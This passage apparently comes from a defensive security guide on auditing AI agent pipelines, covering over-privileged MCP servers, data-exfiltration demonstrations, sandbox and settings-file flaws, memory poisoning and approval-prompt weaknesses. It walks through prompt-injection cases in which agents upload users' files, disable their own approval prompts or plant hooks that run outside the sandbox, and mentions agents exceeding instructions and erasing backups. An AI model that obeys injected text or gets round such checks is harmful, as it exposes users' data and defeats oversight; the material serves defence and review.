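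Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let callers run commands without logging in. The count is based largely on the tools' names and descriptions, so some may do less than described. Where the description is accurate, a stranger can run commands on the server's machine and collect any keys stored there.

Of the 464 servers, 193 were gone three days later, which fits the impression that many are experiments, but even an experimental server can hold its developer's real cloud key.

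Both scans cover only servers that can be reached from the internet. They miss servers inside company networks and those that run on a user's own computer, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. An outsider can't call a local server directly, but the server's keys may grant just as much access, and it can still act on injected text.

### Tools with more access than they use

Code and setup instructions reveal some excess permissions that scans can't. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to databases. For each server, it compared the access requested in the setup instructions with the operations in the code, and sorted both into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administering the database.

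The instructions for 207 of the servers (81.5%) specified a higher level of access than the code used. Forty-seven specified complete control of the database, although the code in 31 of those only read or added records. One recommended an unrestricted account for a program that read three tables. Forty-six of the projects (18.1%) had published credentials in their code.

The comparison misses queries that don't appear in the code. If a server has a tool that runs any query, the model writes the queries at run time, so some of the 207 may use more access than the researchers could see. Some users will also have ignored the instructions and created an account with fewer permissions. Still, the instructions for a large majority of these projects called for access that the visible code didn't need.

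Ma and colleagues also set up a server that was meant only to produce reports but had an administrator's credential. Manipulated input led it to delete a table of user data, and the database accepted the command because the account had permission to delete data. A separate database account with read-only access would have blocked the deletion. The researchers call such accounts a strong baseline, but many servers share one account, so the database can't distinguish one server from another. The team's own tool enforces a limit on each server from outside, and it reduced the median number of queries handled per second by 13.6%.

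Reputable servers can also give an agent too much access. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counts more than 90 tools in GitHub's official MCP server, including one that deletes files. Most host applications gave users no easy way to allow only the safe tools, and almost all automatically enabled any new tools a server added. A reviewer's list of permissions can therefore go out of date even if the user changes nothing.

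Automated tools can help with the inventory. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system functions. Such counts show what a program can do, which may be no more than it should do. A web-page reader, for example, has to use the network.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built a scanner that reports risky abilities and suggests restrictions. They tested it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Reading the code worked for the two Python servers but failed for all seven JavaScript servers, because the scanner can't yet analyse JavaScript. Running the servers in a sealed environment and watching their behaviour caught all nine. The test included no safe servers, so it didn't measure the false-alarm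 rate. A person still has to decide which abilities the task requires.

### How to check an agent's credentials

A reviewer should first list every secret that the agent's process can read. The documentation isn't a reliable source for this, so it is better to run a small program, under the agent's account and in its environment, that records the names of the secrets but not their values. The list should cover environment variables, configuration files, logs, saved conversations and inherited logins. An agent on a developer's laptop usually runs as that developer, so it may be able to use their SSH keys and any cloud or code-hosting tools that are already logged in. Many cloud machines also supply credentials to the programs that run on them.

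For each secret, the reviewer records its permissions, its lifetime and its owner, meaning the person who can revoke it. The reviewer then compares the permissions granted with those used. Reading the code is a good start, as in the study by Ma and colleagues, but the service's access logs over a normal month are better evidence. If nobody is sure whether the agent needs a permission, the maintainer can remove it in a test copy and see what breaks. Cline's experience shows that the reviewer should also check whether the agent shares a cache, a disk or a machine with a program whose keys grant more access.

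The reviewer should also check who is allowed to call the agent on every channel that can start it or feed it text. Missing permission checks are common in advisories about AI tools. For each action, the reviewer can ask whether the person behind the request could have done the same thing without the agent. If not, code outside the model should check that person's rights, or the maintainer should approve the action. Otherwise the agent may be acting as a confused deputy.

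The last check is revocation. The maintainer revokes a key, sends a harmless request with it, and confirms that the service refuses the request. This takes a few minutes, and Cline would have learned from it that its npm token still worked.

Suppose a reviewer does all this for the issue-sorting agent. The listing program finds the agent's three known keys and also a token for publishing packages, which the maintainer left in a settings file a year ago.

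| Credential | Owner and lifetime | Permissions the agent uses | Permissions it never uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Maintainer; no expiry | Read code, read issues, comment, add labels | Change code, publish releases |
| Model API key | Maintainer's employer; no expiry | Call the model | Read files that colleagues uploaded |
| Cloud key | A contributor who has left; no expiry | Write test logs | Read files, delete files, create new storage |
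| Publishing token | Maintainer; no expiry | None | Publish packages, withdraw packages |

The four credentials carry 14 permissions, but the agent uses only six. Some permissions are riskier than others. The publishing token should be deleted first, because someone who stole it could reach every user of the project's packages. The cloud key needs a new owner before anyone can rely on revoking it.

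The caller check finds a subtler problem when the agent can add labels to an issue but a stranger can only open it and comment. If a label starts an automated build, the stranger can start an unauthorized build by persuading the agent to apply that label. The maintainer can prevent this in ordinary code by restricting the agent to a short list of harmless labels.

The agent also runs scripts that strangers attach to their bug reports. If a script runs in the agent's own environment, it can read all four credentials without any prompt injection. These scripts therefore need to run in a separate environment that contains no credentials. After these changes, a hijacked agent could still post misleading comments, misapply harmless labels, fill the storage with junk and run up the model bill, so the maintainer should also set limits on storage and spending.

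## Attack demonstrations: what to check about outbound traffic

Narrow credentials limit what a hijacked agent can do with them, but the agent can still send out whatever it has read. The best evidence on this comes from demonstrations in which researchers attack a working product, usually with made-up files, and record what data gets out.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people who combine tools from different sources can stay safe only by avoiding the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Data theft needs all three. Untrusted content lets the attacker give the agent instructions, private data is what the attacker wants to steal, and the outbound channel carries that data to the attacker. A hijacked agent can still do other damage, such as deleting files, when one part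 is missing.

Untrusted content is hard to keep out because it can arrive through the user. In February 2026, in an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but it also told the agent to send a file of cloud keys to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 tries. A filter that looks for instructions in web pages would not have caught this prompt, because it came through the user.

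Private data is hard to remove because it is often the reason for having the agent. That leaves outbound traffic, which *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, calls the only part where a limit is realistically enforceable. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT applies this principle by limiting outgoing requests, and it doesn't try to keep injected text away from the model. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomes this approach because it doesn't rely on another AI system to judge each request.

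### Six routes out

| Route | How the data leaves | In the issue-sorting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | A web request contains the data, often in the address itself | The web-page reader, or a test script with network access |
| Automatic loading | An e-mail or chat program loads an image or preview whose address contains the data | A comment that includes an outside image |
| Name lookup | The computer looks up a made-up site name that contains the data | Any tool that accepts an address |
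| Message or comment | The text contains the data | The public comment |
| Upload to a permitted service | The agent puts the data in an account that the attacker controls | The model company or the storage provider |
| Server-side request forgery | A server fetches an address for an outsider | The MCP server that reads web pages |

Name lookups are easy to overlook. A computer has to look up a site's name before it connects, so data placed in the name can leak even when the site doesn't exist.

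Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an old web flaw. A server that fetches pages for its callers often sits inside a private network, so an outsider who gives it an internal address may get back a page they couldn't reach directly. A common target is the metadata service, an internal address on many cloud machines that supplies programs with credentials. Checking the address first doesn't always help because, as *MCP-38* points out, a site's name can point to a harmless machine during the check and an internal one afterwards.

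If an agent can call a server, an attacker may not need to contact that server directly. *CVE-2025-5276* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an SSRF flaw in every version of mcp-markdownify-server, an open-source tool that converts web pages to plain text. A crafted prompt could make the agent call the tool with an address the attacker chose.

Padilla found signs of SSRF in 29 of the 414 internet-facing MCP servers tested (7%), while *MCP-38* cites an industry estimate of up to 30%. Padilla's figure has a clearer basis, but some of the 29 may be false alarms. The test could count a server as vulnerable if it took at least five seconds longer than usual to answer a request for a metadata address. A slow answer doesn't prove that the server reached that address.

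One confirmed case is mcp-atlassian, an open-source server with more than four million downloads that connects agents to Atlassian's workplace software. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* reports that a caller could use server-side request forgery (SSRF) to misdirect the server's requests. According to the security firm Bishop Fox, the server also accepted connections from anyone on the same network by default, without a login, and the researchers used the flaw to take cloud credentials and other secret files from a developer's machine. Version 0.17.0 fixed the flaw by restricting which domains the server may contact.

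### Leaks from named agents

Willison's 2025 example of GitHub's official MCP server is the closest to the issue-sorting agent. The server alone supplied all three parts of the trifecta, because it could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests. A stranger's issue could therefore lead an agent to use these ordinary features to copy private data into a pull request that the stranger could see.

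In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, two days after its release. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user connects a folder of confidential property documents and adds a file from the internet that is supposed to teach the agent a skill. The file contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for an analysis, the agent uploads a loan estimate, including part of a social security number, to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval.

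Cowork blocked traffic to almost every outside domain, but it had to allow Anthropic's own, and anyone with an Anthropic account can upload files there. The hidden instructions included the attacker's key, and the network filter let the request through because it went to an approved address. Rehberger had described this route in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged that report without fixing the problem. Anthropic has since added a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic. It accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that copy of Cowork, so it rejects an attacker's key.

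PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) describes a leak through images that load automatically. Microsoft's agent normally asks before it sends a message, but not when the recipient is its own user. PromptArmor added five malicious lines to an 81-line skill file and asked the agent to summarize the week's work. The agent then sent the user a Teams message containing images whose addresses included download links for the user's files. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images and thereby sent the attacker the links, which anyone could use to download the files.

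The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor treats it as a risk of the product's design rather than a bug. The remedy it offers is a setting for administrators, not a fix from Microsoft. The setting blocks file downloads but also disables some everyday functions.

An agent can also leak data through the links it chooses to follow. Claude's web-reading tool would not open addresses the model had made up, but it could follow links on pages it had already read. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site where the links Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

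### Isolation in agentic browsers

An agentic browser, such as Comet, has a built-in agent. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that the agent undermines this separation by bringing text from many sites into one conversation.

The post divides the system into four trust zones: the conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Each tool moves data between zones. An attacker can steal data when the tools together supply all three parts of the trifecta, as they did in Comet.

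In one test, the researchers sent an Instagram user a malicious direct message. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent leaked contact names or parts of other messages. In another test, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the results, and sent it to an outside site. The researchers also got data out through name lookups and ordinary web searches.

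Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers can't tell which products were vulnerable or whether anyone has fixed them. But *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a study of seven such browsers, supports the general finding. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious site could use a successful prompt injection to make the agent steal content from other sites.

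Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. An agent that has read nothing from outside could send requests freely. After reading one site, it could contact only that site, and after reading two, it could contact none. This would stop most theft between sites, but it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops and then ordering from one. It would not stop every leak within a site. In the Instagram case, the agent could have sent the stolen data through Instagram's own chat, which the rule would allow. The post also recommends a simpler measure, which is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins.

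### How often these attacks work

A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often the attack would work on other users, let alone how often anyone tries it.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) report a controlled experiment at eBay. They asked a small agent to summarise web pages that contained malicious instructions, and recorded the network traffic. The agent leaked data in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of those its answer looked harmless. The 88% is a poor estimate of the leak rate for commercial agents, because the team tested only one small model, gave it hardly any standing instructions and put the secret directly in its input. The finding that a leak need not show in the answer is more likely to apply to commercial agents, because an agent's answer and its tool calls are separate outputs.

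Newer models resist injection much better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in July 2026 with three recent models and an automatic check on the agent's actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks like these is probably below about 0.4%. However, the test covered only 72 scenarios, and Willison would like more independent confirmation.

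An attack's success rate also depends heavily on where the malicious text is. Anthropic says that in a standard test of Claude Opus 4.7, attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5 or 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. PromptArmor repeated its Copilot attack with the same model and succeeded, probably because the malicious lines were in a skill file, which an agent is supposed to obey. So a reviewer should test every kind of file the agent reads rather than rely on the model's general score.

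### Enforcement outside the model

Lan and colleagues also compared defences, with 30 runs for each. A firm warning in the agent's standing instructions reduced leaks from 100% of runs to 67%. Labels marking the web page as untrusted made no difference. A list of allowed domains stopped every leak, but this result was almost guaranteed because the attacker's domain was not on the list. The list works because ordinary code enforces it, regardless of the model's output.

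The safest starting point is to block all network access and then allow only the connections the task needs. Claude Code's sandbox does this, and Anthropic has published the sandbox's code. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, so a strict boundary can make an agent more convenient to use.

AgentBound, a system by Bühler and colleagues, sets separate limits for each MCP server. It is modeled on Android, where an app has to declare the permissions it needs. Each server gets a manifest, a short file listing the permissions it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. The user then approves particular folders and web addresses, and AgentBound runs the server in a sealed environment that blocks access to everything else. The server's code doesn't have to change.

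The researchers had a model write manifests for 296 popular servers, 83% of which needed outgoing connections. They asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results, but 74% never replied. The reported accuracy of 80.9% appears to be based on 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable. In a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The model's manifests matched these on 96.5% of individual permissions, but only 28 of the 48 matched completely. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which are more likely to break a server than to expose it.

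AgentBound stopped nine test attacks, including one in which a map server secretly switched to a different address. It added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to server startup and less than a millisecond to each operation, which is little compared with the time a model takes to reply. But it couldn't stop an attack that stayed within the approved permissions, such as one that changed the recipient of a payment.

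Lists of allowed domains have the same weakness. They control which machine the agent contacts, but not whose account receives the data. After the Cowork leak, Anthropic began to think of such a list as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain also allows everything the agent can do there. If the domain accepts uploads from anyone, an attacker needs only an account there to receive the data.

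Lists can also contain plain mistakes. The default list for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a public site that records any request sent to it. Salesforce's agent allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received the e-mail addresses of sales leads. Salesforce corrected its list and restricted the links its agent can produce.

### Testing with planted markers

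A reviewer should first list every destination the pipeline contacts and note who else could receive data there. The reviewer can draft this list from the configuration, and a day of recorded traffic will usually add to it. Built-in tools need a separate check because they may bypass the main filter. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* says that Cowork's web search and web fetch bypass it. Remote MCP servers also send requests from their own networks, which the reviewer can't monitor.

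The next step is to plant markers in a test copy of the pipeline. A marker is a made-up string that has no value and appears nowhere else. Each place where the agent can read private data gets a different marker, so a leaked marker identifies its source. Anthropic used a marker after its internal exercise because employees had discussed the successful prompt on Slack, which some of the company's agents read. The team added the marker to the discussion to find out whether any agent picked it up.

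The agent then does its normal tasks with input that includes an outsider's instructions. A plain request to repeat something from an unrelated file is enough for a first test. The reviewer should repeat each task many times, because a model can behave differently on each run. The reviewer should also run the tasks with clean input, which leaves out the outsider's instructions. Lan and colleagues did 120 clean runs, and none contacted the attacker's server, so they could attribute the leaks to the malicious pages.

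The reviewer should record outbound traffic, including DNS lookups, from outside the agent's environment. The agent's own log is a weak substitute because, as Anthropic notes, a successful theft appears there as an authorised request. Most web traffic is encrypted, so to read what the agent sends, the reviewer also needs a proxy whose certificate the test environment trusts.

Searching the traffic for the marker can miss a leak, because an agent may encode the marker or send it in pieces. In tests by Lan and colleagues, at least one request still got out in about 77% of runs when the secret was split into four parts, compared with 99% when the agent sent it whole. The reviewer therefore needs an explanation for every destination that isn't on the map, whether or not the marker appears in the traffic to it. The reviewer should also use an ordinary e-mail or chat program to open each message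 the agent sends, since the Copilot leak happened only when the user opened the message.

To test for server-side request forgery (SSRF), the reviewer gives the address of a server they control to each tool that accepts addresses, then checks where the request comes from. The tool should refuse internal addresses, including when an outside page redirects to one.

### The issue-sorting agent's public comments

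The issue-sorting agent has to reach the code host, the model company and the storage provider. The maintainer can block the agent from reaching anything else and give strangers' test scripts no network access. Because of the Cowork leak, the proxy should also reject any key for the model company except the maintainer's.

Linked web pages are harder to handle safely because an issue can link to any site. If the model chooses which links to open, its choices can leak data, as they did with Claude's web tool. To avoid this, ordinary code could fetch the first few links in every issue before the model sees anything private.

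The agent's public comments can't be blocked, because posting them is its job. A comment that leaks data would still reach a proxy as a valid request, with the right token, to the right repository. A reviewer can test for this by planting one marker in the agent's saved notes and another in a private repository that belongs to the same maintainer, then filing an issue from a stranger's account. If the second marker appears in a public comment, the repository token has too much read access, which is the same problem as in the GitHub example from 2025.

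The maintainer can't remove the agent's outbound channel, so they have to remove its access to private data. The token should work only on the public repository and have only the permissions the agent uses, and the notes should contain nothing confidential. Almost everything the agent can read will then already be public.

The maintainer could also approve each comment by hand, but approval is a weak safeguard. Claude Code's users accepted about 93% of its permission requests, and in a study of 1,053 paid testers that Willison cites, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. Ordinary code is more dependable for simple rules. For example, it can remove externally hosted images from every comment before posting, so that opening the issue doesn't make a reader's browser send a request to the attacker.

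## Case reports: what to check about files and settings an agent can write

Many limits on an agent's credentials and network traffic are stored in files. An agent that can change those files may be able to remove the limits. Security advisories are the best evidence on this risk because they usually explain how a flaw worked and what fixed it, but they can't show how common such flaws are.

### How a write becomes control

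An agent gains control by writing to a file or setting when a program, or the agent in a later session, acts on what it wrote. An agent that can edit its own settings may be able to turn off approval prompts, and one that can edit its tool list can add an MCP server. Build scripts determine what runs the next time someone builds the software. Hooks are commands that a program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. The agent reads instruction files and saved memory in later sessions.

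Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes a simple case from 2025. A prompt injection made the coding agent edit a project's settings file to turn off its own approval prompts, which gave the attacker full control of the developer's machine. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 and classes it as command injection, but a reader wouldn't know from that label to check the settings file.

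OpenClaw's developers needed three fixes for a similar problem. The agent had a tool for changing the settings of the gateway, OpenClaw's central control program. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), the agent could use it to switch off command approval without the user noticing. Version 2026.3.28 fixed this, but according to a later entry in the same database, the agent could still change settings for the sandbox, plugins, hooks and MCP servers. Version 2026.4.20 blocked those changes too.

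The third advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), traces the flaw to a list of forbidden settings that the developers kept by hand, which fell behind as they added new settings to the program. In version 2026.4.23 they replaced it with a short list of settings that the agent may change, and the tool now refuses all other changes. The agent can't change a new setting until the developers add it to the list, so forgetting to update the list no longer gives the agent a dangerous ability.

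### Writing outside the intended folder

Path traversal happens when a program builds a file path from untrusted text and the path leads outside the intended folder. A symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location, can have the same effect even if the path looks correct.

GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has a Path Traversal in Plugin Installation* (2026) describes an installer that named each plugin's folder after the name in the plugin's description file. A crafted name could make it write the plugin's files one level above the extensions folder, in the folder where OpenClaw keeps its state, and possibly overwrite files there. The fixed installer checks the name and confirms that the final location is in the extensions folder. An attacker still had to persuade someone to install the malicious plugin, which is risky even without this flaw.

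OpenClaw's installer for skills, which are packages of instructions and tools, had a similar flaw. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-h7f7-89mm-pqh6* (2026) reports that a skill could specify a download folder outside its own tools folder. The developers added a check to restrict the path, but GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-vhwf-4x96-vqx2* (2026) describes a gap in it. The installer checked the path as text and later used the same path to write the files, so someone with access to the machine could redirect it in between, for example with a symbolic link. The installer now finds the real location immediately after the check and uses that location for every later step.

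According to CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report*, these flaws recurred because each module had its own path checks instead of sharing one mechanism. Trail of Bits had criticised a similar practice in Gradio.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532*, the sandbox in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, could use a working directory generated by the model as the folder where writing was allowed. The model could then write anywhere the user's account permitted, although the sandbox still blocked network access. Since version 0.39.0, the writable folder has depended on where the user started the session.

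### Writing a file that another program runs

A path check doesn't help when the dangerous file is inside the permitted folder. Git, the program that tracks changes to code, keeps its settings and hooks in a subfolder of each project. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes how a hijacked agent in the code editor Cursor could plant a hook in that subfolder, which Git would then run automatically outside Cursor's sandbox.

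Claude Code made one of its settings files read-only inside the sandbox but left another unprotected if that file didn't exist at startup, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026). Malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add hooks that would run outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. A reviewer who checked only existing files would have missed this flaw.

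| Component | Failure | Severity out of 10 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw settings tool, first fix | Agent could switch off command approval | 8.2 | 2026.3.28 |
| OpenClaw settings tool, second fix | Agent could change other protected settings | 6.0 | 2026.4.20 |
| OpenClaw settings tool, third fix | List of forbidden settings was out of date | 8.8 | 2026.4.23 |
| OpenClaw plugin installer | Wrote outside the extensions folder | 8.1 | 2026.2.1 |
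| Codex CLI sandbox | Model could set the writable folder | 8.6 | 0.39.0 |
| Cursor sandbox | Agent could write Git hooks | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Code sandbox | Missing settings file had no protection | 7.7 | 2.1.2 |

The scores are a rough guide at best. OpenCVE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) lists the flaw at 7.7, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25725* lists it at 10.0, apparently on an older version of the scale. The second and third OpenClaw advisories concern the same tool but differ by almost three points. A reviewer learns more by asking what a flaw would let an attacker do in the pipeline under review.

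### Writing text that a later session trusts

Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco showed how an attacker could plant text in Claude Code's memory through a malicious package that the agent installed with the user's approval. The package's setup script overwrote the agent's memory files for every project. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each file into the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. When the researchers asked where to store an API key, the agent recommended, without warning, a source file that would become part of the shared code.

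Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. But it told the researchers that it fully trusts the machine's user, including any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This is reasonable, since a malicious setup script can already do almost anything the user can. But planted memory can remain after the package that planted it is removed, and few people would think to look for it. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* argues that memory deserves the same scrutiny as credentials.

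Planting the text through prompt injection alone seems harder. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with four models and found that outside content rarely made an agent overwrite its memory files. But instructions already in those files could affect the current session and later ones. Such instructions could get there without injection, because people copy instruction files from public repositories.

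Planted text doesn't always work, though. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested files that told agents to leave defensive checks out of their code. Across 36 tasks, the share of secure results changed by between -8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Perhaps a general instruction to write weaker code has less effect than an order to do one specific thing, the kind Gadgil and colleagues planted.

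The same study found that users can't rely on the agent to tell them about such a file. Claude Code mentioned it in about two thirds of its final messages, while another agent, OpenCode, almost never did. Some agents flagged the file as an attack but still wrote vulnerable code.

The way a program stores text can also give the text too much authority. The GitLab Advisory Database lists a flaw in which OpenClaw recorded messages sent from one session to another as if the user had written them. A model reading that record could mistake another agent's message for an instruction from the user.

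### What an approval prompt can catch

Many agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file. This works only if the prompt shows the whole action, the program carries out exactly that action, and the user is paying attention.

OpenClaw has had flaws that hid part of what users were asked to approve. Its Mac app displayed only the first 240 characters of a message that came through a link, but acted on the full message after the user clicked "Run", according to NVD's *CVE-2026-26320*. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), published in July, describes a similar flaw in which the approval window shortened very long commands, so a user could approve a command after seeing only its harmless beginning. That flaw scored 8.0, and version 2026.5.18 fixed it.

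Even a fully displayed command may not reveal its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary build command in a project with a malicious dependency. The user sees only the command, while the dependency reads an SSH key and changes the user's settings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an action's effects may never appear in the finished code, so reviewing that code may not reveal them either.

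In other cases the program ran something different from what the user had approved. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) describes a flaw that let someone get approval to run a script and then rewrite it before it ran. The developers' first fix, on 7 March 2026, covered only some kinds of script. A maintainer found two more the next day, and the complete fix followed on 9 March. OpenClaw now records the script's contents at approval and won't run the script if they have changed.

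GitHub Advisory Database's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* covers a related flaw, in which the prompt showed only the inner part of a command and left out the program that would run it. An earlier attempt to strengthen approvals introduced another flaw. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's Node system.run approval hardening wrapper semantic drift* (2026), version 2026.3.1 rewrote some commands in a way that could run a different script from the one the user had approved. A reviewer should therefore test the fix as well as the original flaw.

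User attention is the weakest part. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so this doesn't prove the users were careless. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own code, but the decline over a session is hard to dismiss.

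People pay more attention to approval requests when they are larger and less frequent. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Asking users to approve one plan may be better than asking them to approve 50 separate commands, provided that ordinary code then enforces the plan.

Anthropic's alternative is an automatic check by another model, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Anthropic has an interest in that result because it sells the product, and fewer interruptions make the product more attractive. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, reports an earlier test in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions.

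That check also skipped file changes inside the project, on the grounds that users can review them through version control. This makes sense for source code, but Git doesn't track its own hooks or ignored files. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of commercial agents that found users often have to choose between repeated prompts and an automatic check they can't inspect.

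### Undoing mistakes

Agents also destroy files when no attacker is involved. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them, while prompt injection contributed to only 21.

Of the 207 reports with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they quickly restored.

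The researchers' remedy is a file system called YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent the effects of each command. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less input from the user.

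This approach moves the user's decision to the end, when the actual changes are visible. But it works only for files, so it can't retrieve a sent message or undo a deletion on someone else's server.

### How to check an agent's write paths

A reviewer should start by listing every file that changes during a test run. The reviewer should use a disposable machine and compare its disk before and after the run, covering everywhere the agent's account can write, because Git reports changes only within the project. This comparison misses files that the agent creates and then deletes, so the reviewer also needs the operating system's log of file operations. The list should also include changes to outside records, such as issues or database entries.

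The reviewer then marks each file that can affect what runs later or what the agent is allowed to do. The obvious ones are settings, tool lists, hooks, build scripts, instruction files and memory. To catch flaws like the one in Claude Code, the reviewer should also find out which files each program would load if they existed and check whether the agent can create them.

The reviewer next checks path resolution. In the test copy, they supply names and links that lead to a harmless marker file outside the permitted folder, and confirm that the program refuses to access it. The test should cover plugin and skill installers, downloads and archives, on every operating system the tool supports. The code should confirm that the final location is within a boundary the user set, and then write to that same location.

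The agent's settings should be outside its workspace, in files that its account can read but not change. If the agent needs to change a setting, it can use a tool that allows only a short list of changes. If the pipeline has approval prompts, the reviewer should test them with a very long command and with a script that changes after approval.

Finally, the reviewer should test whether each kind of outside action can be reversed. A backup is a safeguard only if the agent can't delete it. At PocketOS, an agent erased the backups along with the database.

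### The issue-sorting agent's files

Suppose the reviewer runs the issue-sorting agent on a batch of test issues and gets this list.

| What the agent changes | What acts on it later | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The copy of the code, including hooks and build scripts | Git and later tests | Delete the copy after each issue |
| Its notes | The model, in every later session | Store only fixed fields, such as issue number and label |
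| Its settings and tool list | The agent's program, at the next start | Move them out of the workspace and make them read-only |
| Test logs in cloud storage | Maintainers looking into a bug | Keep earlier versions that the agent can't delete |
| Comments and labels | Readers and automated builds | Limit the number per night and permit only harmless labels |

Strangers' scripts now run in an environment without credentials, but they can still leave a Git hook in the copy of the code. If the agent's main program later uses Git there, the hook will run with access to the repository token. All Git commands on that copy should therefore run in the same credential-free environment as the scripts.

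The notes are a problem because the agent writes them after reading strangers' issues. A month later, a saved sentence such as "the maintainer prefers to skip tests for this contributor" would look like the maintainer's own instruction. Limiting the notes to fixed fields leaves little room for such sentences, but it also stops the agent from recording anything unexpected, so the maintainer may have to keep a separate file of advice by hand.

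The reviewer also finds that the agent names each log after the issue's title, which lets a stranger supply part of a file path. Naming the logs by issue number removes that risk.

Comments are the hardest to reverse. The maintainer can delete one from the website, but subscribers may already have received it by e-mail. A limit of 20 comments a night can't recall those e-mails, but it will stop a hijacked agent from posting thousands.

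## Code analysis at scale: what to check about input parsing

When an agent passes untrusted text to a shell, a file reader or a model, some program must determine which parts are data and which are commands. Mistakes at this step are common in agent tools. Researchers can search thousands of repositories for them automatically, so the evidence on parsing covers far more projects than incident reports or attack demonstrations do. But an automated search finds only the kinds of flaw it was designed to detect, and the totals vary enormously depending on how a flaw is defined.

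### Following untrusted text through code

Taint analysis, often a form of static analysis, tracks untrusted data through a program. The analyser marks the data where it enters (the source) and follows it through each variable and function. It reports any path on which the data reaches a dangerous operation (the sink) without first passing through code that makes it safe (a sanitiser).

Suppose the issue-sorting agent has a tool that searches the project's history for earlier fixes. The model supplies a phrase to search for, usually the issue's title. A programmer could write the tool in Python in either of these ways:

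```python
# Unsafe: a shell reads the phrase as part of a command
subprocess.run("git log --grep=" + phrase, shell=True)

# Safe: the phrase stays a single value, and no shell reads it
subprocess.run(["git", "log", "--grep=" + phrase])
```

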